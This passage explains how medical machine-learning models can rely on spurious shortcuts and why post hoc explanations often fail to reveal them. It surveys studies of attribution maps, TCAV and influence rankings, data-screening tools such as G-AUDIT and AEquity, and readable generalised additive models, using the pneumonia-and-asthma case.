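Many papers also didn't make clear whether the test data had been used to develop the model. Only 47% of the 2023 papers explicitly reported an untouched test set, and 37% were unclear. In a simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 conference, the unclear share had risen to 74%. If developers use the test data to choose between models, they may select one that relies on a shortcut, as happened with the validation data in the breast MRI experiment, and they have no separate data left to detect it.

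Only one of the 2023 papers reported confidence intervals, and the usual way of calculating them can make results look far too certain because it treats every video frame as independent. A video contains thousands of frames, but frames from the same operation show the same patient and usually the same surgeon and equipment. Reinke and colleagues recalculated the intervals for two tasks to account for this. The intervals became a little more than twice as wide for outlining instruments, and 7 to 13 times as wide for recognising surgical actions, depending on the measure. The interval of ±14 points in the averaging example was also calculated as if the 50 cases were independent, and would be wider if they came from only a few patients.

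The same paper shows that average scores can hide poor performance on some of the data. The researchers compared seven algorithms for outlining individual instruments, scoring each from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). The overall scores suggested stable performance, but in the 260 of 2,231 frames where instruments crossed each other, the median score was typically 0.34 lower, and for one algorithm it was 0.52 lower. Smoke and motion blur caused smaller drops.

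## Why explanations of an opaque model often fail to reveal the feature

When test scores cannot show which features a model relies on, we can find out by reading its parameters if the model is very small. The linear classifier for cows and camels had one weight for the animal and one for the ground, so the second weight showed how much it relied on the ground. The image network ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and none of them is the weight on the hospital marker. The marker's pixels pass through about 50 layers that mix them with other pixels, and the effect of each parameter depends on many others, so a person could read every parameter without learning the decision rule.

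Unless developers choose a model simple enough to read, the model is opaque, and an auditor has to infer its rule from its outputs or from post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's decisions that a separate method produces.

### Three kinds of explanation

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heat map, gives each pixel in an image a number for how important it is to one of a trained model's possible answers. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how much the model's score for that answer would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

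Gradients can miss features that matter. Suppose a model's pneumonia score is twice the brightness of a marker, up to a maximum of 1, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. At full brightness the score has levelled off, so the gradient is zero, although the marker accounts for the whole score. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients on a path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all black, to the real image $x$. The importance of pixel *i* for the score *F* is

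$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

which is 1 for the marker in this example. But with a black baseline, every black pixel gets an importance of zero, so a black marker would never show up on the map. Other variants include SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

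TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the auditor chooses, such as "hospital tag":

1. The auditor collects images that contain the concept and images that do not.
2. The network processes them, and the auditor records the activations in one of its layers.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights define a direction that stands for the concept.
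4. For images of a given class, the method calculates whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for the class.

The output is a score for each pair of concept and class.

Training-point ranking starts from a test image and produces a list of training images, ordered by their influence on the model's loss for that test image. A common way to estimate the influence of training image $x_i$ on test image $x_t$ is

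$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula approximates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more and the model were trained again.

### A test with planted features

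*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested all three kinds of explanation on models with a known fault. The models estimated age from X-rays of children's hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background as a spurious feature in the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children just before puberty.

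They then checked that each model really relied on the planted feature. Their "spurious score" is

$$P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big),$$

where *j* is the class with the planted feature and $x^{+}$ is image $x$ with the feature added. It is the share of images from other predicted classes that switch to class *j* when the feature appears. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The score measures reliance directly, but only someone who already knows the feature can calculate it.

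Adebayo and colleagues evaluated the attribution maps by measuring how similar pairs of maps looked. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. "Gradient methods" covers plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Tag: gradient methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
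|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known feature: spurious model's map of an image with the feature, and an ideal map of the feature alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown feature: spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the feature | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the feature | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

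The first row shows that the maps picked out the tag reasonably well when the image contained it, but not the blur.

In the second row, a high value is bad because it means that a spurious model's map looks like a normal model's. Guided backpropagation was the best method for a known tag and the worst here. The other methods' low values mean that the two models' maps did look different, but an auditor usually has no normal counterpart to compare a model with. Even with one, a difference between the maps would not identify the feature.

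The third row concerns maps that highlight a feature the model ignores, and the dog pictures gave the clearest example. The plain gradient map of a *normal* model matched the ideal map of the tag with a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the spurious model. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which of the two models relied on it.

TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the spurious features, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the six clinical concepts for hand X-rays, such as the wrist and certain finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also tried a version that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

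Training-point ranking worked for all three features if the test image contained the feature. In that case, the top of the list held more training images with the feature when the model was spurious than when it was normal. But the ranking could also falsely reassure an auditor. A standard check is whether the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and the spurious models did better on this check than the normal one. This makes sense because all the training images with the tag had the same label.

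### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models, some of them normal and some spurious. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw either one kind of explanation or, in the control group, only the model's predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features and left the others blind. The table gives the median ratings:

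| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blind | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blind participants rated the spurious model 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none, so the explanations made them somewhat more cautious. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and none of these groups conclusively rejected the model. Participants who saw training-point rankings also rated the normal model 3, so their caution was not specific to the spurious model.

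Among the warned participants, only those given TCAV rejected the spurious model. A warning alone did not help, since the control group still gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 on a five-point scale. This measure is coarse, but the ratings are consistent with the results for the explanations themselves. The methods were most useful for confirming a suspicion about a visible feature.

### When the feature is not in the image

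Most demonstrations of attribution maps use an image that contains the spurious feature, and the maps can work well in this situation. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on speech with planted coughs. When a recording contained a cough, the explanation located it with an AUROC of 0.92.

An auditor who does not suspect the feature may never look at such an input. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays have a tag, and the auditor inspects the maps of 50 random images. The chance that none of the 50 has a tag is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. All the maps will then show hands, with no tag to highlight. If one image does have a tag, the auditor still has to notice it and recognise it as a problem.

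Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to tell sheep from cows and added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no red squares, and the network often mistook the sheep in them for cows. They examined one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights the regions of an image that most affect the network's answer. The resulting map mainly highlighted the sheep, so someone looking at it might conclude that the network had found the animal and merely confused two similar species.

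Bacha and George found the square by applying attribution to the training images instead. They first scored each training image by

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\text{train}})\big),$$

which is high if a training step that lowers the loss on the training image would also lower it on the test image. They then calculated how *S* would change if each pixel of the training image changed. For the most influential training image, a sheep with a red square, the resulting map highlighted the square much more than the animal.

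This is only one example, and it depended on the map as well as the ranking. If all the training images of sheep had the square, as the description suggests, any list of influential sheep would have shown it too. Bacha and George therefore ran a larger test. They added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, then put the same patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network mistook more of these ships for dogs, and the maps of the most harmful training images concentrated more on the patch. Because these test images contained the patch, the test does not show how well the method works on images without it. The method also needs access to the training data, and would be less helpful with a feature that people cannot see, such as the traces of a particular scanner.

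In principle, an ordinary attribution map could reveal a missing feature by highlighting where it would have been. The sheep network presumably treated an empty corner as evidence for a cow. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark in the same position on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so its absence was as informative as its presence. The maps of images without the watermark gave that position only about average importance.

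### Highlighting features the model ignores

Clark and colleagues mainly asked whether a highlighted watermark shows that the model relies on it. Besides the uneven data set, they made one with the watermark on half of the cat images and half of the dog images, and one with no watermarks. Models trained on the uneven data relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Models trained on the balanced data scored 0.89 on both tests.

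All five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model.

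In a well-known 2019 example, researchers used an attribution method and concluded that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks even for models trained on images without them. The attribution map alone is therefore weak evidence that the horse classifier relied on the watermark, though it may well have done so.

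An explanation may correctly assign some importance to the watermark even when the model never learned to use it. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the unfamiliar mark slightly affected their outputs. Similarly, the emotion classifier trained on clean speech gave some importance to an added cough. A model trained on the balanced data may also use the watermark legitimately, to work out what the animal underneath looks like. An auditor who sees a highlighted mark cannot tell these cases from a shortcut.

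According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), attribution maps, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have not learned anything. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions using the standard analysis of the time. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

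### Evidence that people cannot see

An explanation might contain evidence of a spurious feature that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues. They first criticised the similarity measures as hard to interpret. In a simple simulation, maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known features, barely below the 1.000 for ideal maps.

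Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each of three planted features (a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the feature and 100 that did not. The classifier was trained on explanations of 70 models of each kind to distinguish between the two. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations of the remaining 60 models, where random guessing would average 50%. The models classified simple computer-generated shapes from two collections, dSprites and 3dshapes.

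| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover the three planted features. All the scores are above chance, so each kind of explanation contained some evidence of the fault. Most surprisingly, with the attribution maps for 3dshapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even for images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would have helped a person.

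This shows that an explanation can carry information about a feature that is absent from the input, which the similarity measures did not establish. It doesn't yet give auditors a way to find an unknown feature. The classifier learned from 140 models labelled by whether they relied on a particular feature. To build such a classifier for a hospital's model, an auditor would first have to suspect a feature and plant it in many other models. The result also doesn't show whether a classifier trained on one feature would recognise another, and real X-rays vary far more than computer-generated shapes.

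Another approach combines explanations from many inputs so that people can see a pattern. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this with sound recordings in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* and found, for example, a model that used laughter to predict applause. Audits of whole data sets build on the same idea.

### Other studies with users

Other experiments with people suggest that attribution maps help in some cases. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes experiments with 1,150 participants, first published in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Maps helped people understand a model that used a biased cue to tell huskies from wolves. On a harder task, with errors from a large collection of everyday photographs, none of the maps did better than the control condition. Fel concludes that the maps can identify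 biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. One suggested reason is that a map shows where the important pixels are but not what the model detects there.

Medical studies have also found little benefit from explanations. In a randomised study, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw image-based explanations, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*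 describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

Explanations can even increase trust in a bad model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that all Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

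Correll and colleagues showed 83 people eight of the model's predictions, with different amounts of accurate but unhelpful information. People who saw the most, including charts of each candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they still agreed with it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Only three participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none fully worked out the rule. The researchers had deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed what the model relied on. The study therefore shows how a selective explanation can mislead people, but it does not measure how well they would do with a complete one.

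People might still use a saliency map more modestly, as a warning about a single prediction. If a chest X-ray model's map highlights something outside the chest, the prediction may deserve less trust. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this idea on two networks trained on the NIH collection. They used 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each prediction, they divided the chest's share of the map's total importance by the chest's share of the image area.

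They then measured how well this ratio separated correct positive findings from false ones. For one network, a DenseNet-121, the ratio's AUROC was 0.48 at the NIH, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence did better at both sites, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69. Adding the ratio to a confidence-based warning system tuned on NIH data did not raise the AUROC by more than about 0.01 at any site. For this network, it made the system worse in Hanoi, because maps focused on the chest went with fewer errors there but with slightly more errors at the NIH once confidence was taken into account.

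The study looked for individual errors rather than reliance on a particular spurious feature, and its ratio is a rough measure of whether a map looks plausible. The ratio could not have detected some shortcuts. For example, the chest drains that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in patients with collapsed lungs lie mostly inside the chest, so a map that highlighted only the drain could still have looked plausible.

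## Screening the data before training

Explanations of an opaque model are most useful to an auditor who already suspects a particular feature. Developers can look for such features in the data before training. Many medical data sets record attributes besides the input and label, such as the patient's age, the hospital and the type of scanner. Screening estimates which of these attributes a model could use as a shortcut.

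### Utility and detectability

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it carries information about the label (its utility) and a model can recover it from the input (its detectability).

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin cancer images from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated high-risk patients. The clinics also used different cameras, and one of them often placed rulers next to the lesions. A model can use the clinic to predict cancer only if cancer rates differ between the clinics and the images contain signs of which clinic they came from. In the breast scans of Won and colleagues, field strength and type of surgery had equal utility, but only field strength, which was probably much easier to detect, ruined the models' accuracy.

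In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration presented G-AUDIT, a method for measuring the two conditions. ICT&health reported in July 2026 that *npj Digital Medicine* had published the study.

### How G-AUDIT works

G-AUDIT needs the inputs *X*, the labels *Y* and the recorded attributes *A*, but no trained diagnostic model. It measures utility as mutual information, which is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

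$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

In the earlier table of two hospitals, half of the patients are ill, so *H(Y)* is 1 bit. Within each hospital, the chance of illness is either 80% or 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the hospital therefore provides 0.28 bits of information about illness. Drenkow and colleagues also normalise the measure and correct it for chance, because an attribute with many categories can seem informative by accident.

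Measuring detectability takes some training:

1. Divide the data set into several parts.
2. Hold out one part and train a model on the others to predict the attribute from the input.
3. Use this model to predict the attribute for the held-out part.
4. Repeat with each part, until every case has a prediction *Â* from a model that was not trained on it.
5. Calculate the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes, *MI(A; Â)*.

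However, a model may predict the attribute by solving the medical task. Suppose the X-rays from the two hospitals contain no trace of where they came from. A network that recognises pneumonia perfectly could assign every ill patient to hospital A and every healthy one to hospital B, and be right 80% of the time.

In *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method for images, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with an imaginary artifact. They left a set of skin images unchanged but randomly labeled some as having the artifact, more often if the lesion was malignant. When the link between the artifact labels and malignancy was strong enough, networks predicted the artifact labels well above chance.

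The remedy is to compare only cases with the same label. Data AUDIT does this with conditional mutual information:

$$CMI(\hat{A};A \mid Y) = H(\hat{A} \mid Y) - H(\hat{A} \mid A, Y).$$

For the imaginary artifact, the confidence interval for this measure always included zero. G-AUDIT instead trains a separate attribute model for each label and then pools the predictions, which can reintroduce some of the problem. If the model for ill patients always predicts hospital A and the model for healthy patients always predicts hospital B, the pooled predictions still correlate with the hospital. But predictions that depend only on the label cannot carry more information about the attribute than the label does, so this effect is small when utility is low, as in the skin images below.

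Conditioning on the label is a mistake when the input and the attribute both influence the label, as when a model predicts death from a patient's condition. Among patients who died, two unrelated causes of death would seem linked, just as pneumonia and broken legs did among hospital patients. Drenkow and colleagues do not condition on the label for such tasks. When the causal direction is unclear, they calculate detectability with and without conditioning.

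The result is a chart of all the attributes by utility and detectability. Those that score high on both deserve attention first. There is no fixed threshold for concern because the values are hard to compare between data sets. Experts still have to judge each attribute, since a real symptom of the disease would also score high on both.

### Estimating the worst case

Utility does not directly tell developers how much accuracy they could lose. G-AUDIT has an optional calibration step that translates it into a drop in AUC, the measure called AUROC in earlier sections:

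1. Create a synthetic attribute with two values that always matches the label.
2. Reverse it in a random share of cases, always less than half, to lower its utility.
3. Insert it into the inputs in a form that is easy to detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position, an extra word or an extra column.
4. Train a model on the real task and test it twice, once with the same link between attribute and label as in training, and once with the attribute contradicting the label in every case.
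5. Record the difference in AUC, and repeat for other levels of utility.

Developers can then look up the drop for a synthetic attribute with the same utility as the real one. If the labels are evenly split, reversing the attribute in 37% of cases gives a utility of about 0.05. Even a utility this low can matter, because it corresponds to a φ of about 0.26, and a φ of 0.25 was enough to bias the photoacoustic classifiers of Bender and colleagues.

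Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound. It is probably pessimistic for a single attribute, because real attributes are usually harder to detect than a planted watermark and their links to the label seldom reverse completely. But a model could combine several attributes and lose more than the estimate for any one of them.

### Do the measures predict harm?

Data AUDIT provides the best evidence that utility and detectability predict harm, through experiments with planted artifacts. Pavlak and colleagues trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions, using 7,387 images from the public HAM10000 collection. In one experiment, they applied strong JPEG compression to 1,000 images, choosing malignant cases more often. As the compression's utility rose, accuracy quickly fell below chance on a test set where the link between compression and malignancy was reversed.

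They also tested whether the method could detect faint artifacts by adding random noise of decreasing strength. Their significance test, which compared the measured detectability with values from shuffled data, flagged noise that a network could recognise with an AUC of only 0.71. It missed noise ten times weaker, which the network could hardly recognise either (AUC 0.53).

In a larger experiment, the test flagged 32 of 36 combinations of artifact and utility as detectable. The other four involved very light compression, which changed the AUC of the cancer models by only 0.0003 on average. Artifacts with higher utility tended to do more damage. Among those with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 depending on the utility. These artifacts were artificial, and real attributes may be related to each other and to the disease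 in more complicated ways.

### Skin images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to three medical data sets. The first was ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images that includes HAM10000. The task was again to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
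| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size are unrelated to cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had shrunk or cropped all the images to the same size before the audit, yet a network could still infer the original dimensions. The calibration gave an estimated worst-case loss of about 0.2 in AUC for these three attributes. The Jerusalem Post's August 2026 article *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* names the same three as the greatest risks.

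Age had almost as much utility as the year but was much harder to detect. Judged by utility alone, it would have looked almost as risky. Age can also be a legitimate clue, so Pavlak and colleagues left it out of their own ranking, along with sex and location on the body.

In their ranking for HAM10000 alone, the image source came first, followed by skin colour, the presence of a ruler, and ink markings. The source's high rank agrees with the ISIC audit, where year and image size were probably proxies for the source. But skin colour, which came second in HAM10000, had no utility in the larger collection. A screening result therefore applies only to the data set screened, and developers should repeat the screening when they add images.

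The ISIC audit excluded images with any missing attribute. This is a weakness because missing values can themselves predict the label, as with the laboratory tests in the section on gaps in data.

### Clinical notes

The second audit covered 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to recognise language that stigmatises patients, and it had three separate parts, covering doubts about a patient's credibility, comments on compliance with medical advice, and descriptions of appearance or demeanour. Each passage contained a keyword with ten words on either side, and annotators had judged the keyword's meaning in context. For example, "claims" may express doubt about the patient in "the patient claims to brush their teeth", but not in "insurance claims".

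For compliance and appearance, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model might therefore learn to recognise notes from surgery or paediatrics and base its predictions on how often stigmatising language typically occurs there, rather than on the passage itself. For credibility, all three attributes had low utility.

Ignoring race and sex would still be risky. All obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the data were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that relied on specialty could therefore treat these groups differently without encoding race or sex directly.

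An earlier study of models trained on the same data provides some independent support. It found that the models probably encoded race and sex only to the extent that specialty could explain. The exception was sex in the credibility task, the task where G-AUDIT found sex most detectable.

### Intensive-care records

The third audit used 34,386 records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. The task was to predict death using 40 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments during the first 24 hours.

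Many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a value was missing. Missing temperatures were easy to detect because the data recorded them as an impossible negative number. Treatments such as ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable. The calibration suggested that some attributes could lower an average model's AUC by as much as 0.2 in the worst case.

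Detectability is less informative for tables like this one than for images, because an attribute may already be one of the model's inputs. The main task is then to decide which attributes the model can legitimately use. A ventilator usually indicates that a patient is seriously ill, but its use also depends on the hospital's habits and equipment.

The researchers ranked the attributes by detectability and by how easily a probe could recover them from a network trained to predict death. The two rankings agreed well, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.92 depending on the kind of model used to measure detectability. Because the results varied, they suggest measuring it with a few models of different complexity.

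### How much data each group needs

Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* presents AEquity, another method for screening health data, which the hospital's researchers published in September 2025. AEquity estimates how hard it is to learn from each group of patients, rather than looking for shortcuts, to help developers decide what data to collect or which label to use.

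Gulamali and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on samples of different sizes from one group and plot the reconstruction error against the sample size. The curvature of this plot gives an estimate of how many examples the group needs. They report this estimate as a base-2 logarithm, so a value one unit higher means twice as many examples.

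Comparing the values of two groups can reveal a problem with the label. For example, developers have used health-care costs to estimate how ill patients are, but Black patients have historically received less care than equally ill White patients, so their costs understate their illness. Gulamali and colleagues tested 1,024 patient records, about 3% of the data. Among patients in the high-cost group, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, or a factor of about 1.4 in the estimated sample size. The difference was not significant when the label was the number of active chronic conditions instead. The comparison therefore helped identify the better label without a trained prediction model.

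The second use is to guide data collection. If the value for both groups combined is lower than for either group alone, developers should collect equal amounts from each. Otherwise, they should collect more from the group that is harder to learn. On chest X-rays, following this advice reduced the difference in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding.

The performance gap between groups can shrink even when the model gets worse for both. For consolidation, a finding in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. The gap shrank only because the AUC fell slightly more for White patients, a difference too small to show in the rounded figures. With a larger network, the gap for collapsed lung barely changed, from 0.074 to 0.070, and the model again did slightly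 worse for both groups.

In a third data set, a national health survey, the choice of which data to collect doesn't clearly follow from the measure. The reported values were 7.0 for White participants, 6.6 for Black participants and 7.0 for both combined. By the rule above, White participants were harder to learn from, but the researchers prioritised data from Black participants. Doing so reduced the gap in predicting deaths by up to 80%.

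AEquity and G-AUDIT can complement each other. Skin colour had no utility in the ISIC images, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if the training data contained too few examples of it. AEquity could help find such a shortage, but it would not detect a hospital marker, and someone has to define the groups first.

### What screening can miss

G-AUDIT cannot screen an attribute that nobody recorded. In one data set, a radiologist had to label by hand the chest drains in patients with collapsed lungs. Drenkow and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about that data set when they write that their procedure would automatically detect such features, which researchers had previously found by inspection. A recorded attribute can sometimes stand in for a missing one, as image size did for the camera. For text, some methods can also search for suspicious patterns that nobody has listed.

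Screening attributes one at a time can miss combinations. Two attributes can each have a utility of zero but together determine the label, like the first two numbers in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task. An attribute with no utility can also harm a model by itself, as the tint did in Nagarajan and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs.

A high score can also be a false alarm. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) points out that attributes such as age or sex may be causally linked to a disease, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is using them as a shortcut or legitimately.

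Even for an attribute that is clearly spurious, a high score shows only that a model could rely on it. Drenkow and colleagues probed a network trained to recognise skin cancer and recovered the year with an F1 score of 0.981 (F1 measures classification accuracy and has a maximum of 1). The network therefore encoded the year, but it may not have used it to diagnose cancer, so the researchers treat a screen's results as hypotheses to test on the trained model.

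## Models simple enough to read

Screening shows what a model could rely on, and if the model is simple enough, developers can read it to see what it actually relies on. The best-known example comes from a study of pneumonia patients in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

The study's aim was to predict which patients would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

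The project also tested a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

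The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

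Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets with a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalised additive model (GAM). The data covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They also tried a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table shows the AUROC for each task:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
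|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable models were about as accurate as the best opaque ones. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, reports that the new model also matched the best of the old neural networks on the pneumonia data.

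### How a generalised additive model works

A GAM has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads from the curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature *j*. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The optional last sum contains terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. A model with such terms is called a GA²M.

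The pneumonia data had 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs. Training first fitted the 46 single-feature terms, then ranked the pairs by how much they improved the fit and kept ten. The resulting 56 graphs are the whole model. The graph for age is flat at about −0.25 up to 50 and climbs to about +0.35 by 85.

Suppose a 60-year-old patient has asthma and is breathing fast. With made-up scores, the model's calculation might look like this:

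| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 |
| Age 60 | −0.1 |
| 40 breaths per minute | +0.3 |
| Asthma | −0.6 |
| Total | −2.6 |

The predicted risk is $1/(1+e^{2.6})$, or about 7%. If the hospital admits patients with a risk above 10%, it will send this patient home. But a doctor who reads the list can see that asthma should not lower the risk. Setting the asthma score to zero raises the total to −2.0 and the risk to 12%. Changing the score to +0.6 raises the risk to 20%.

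The data cannot show which correction is right, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The new score has to come from medical knowledge or new data.

### What else the curves showed

Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious terms that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

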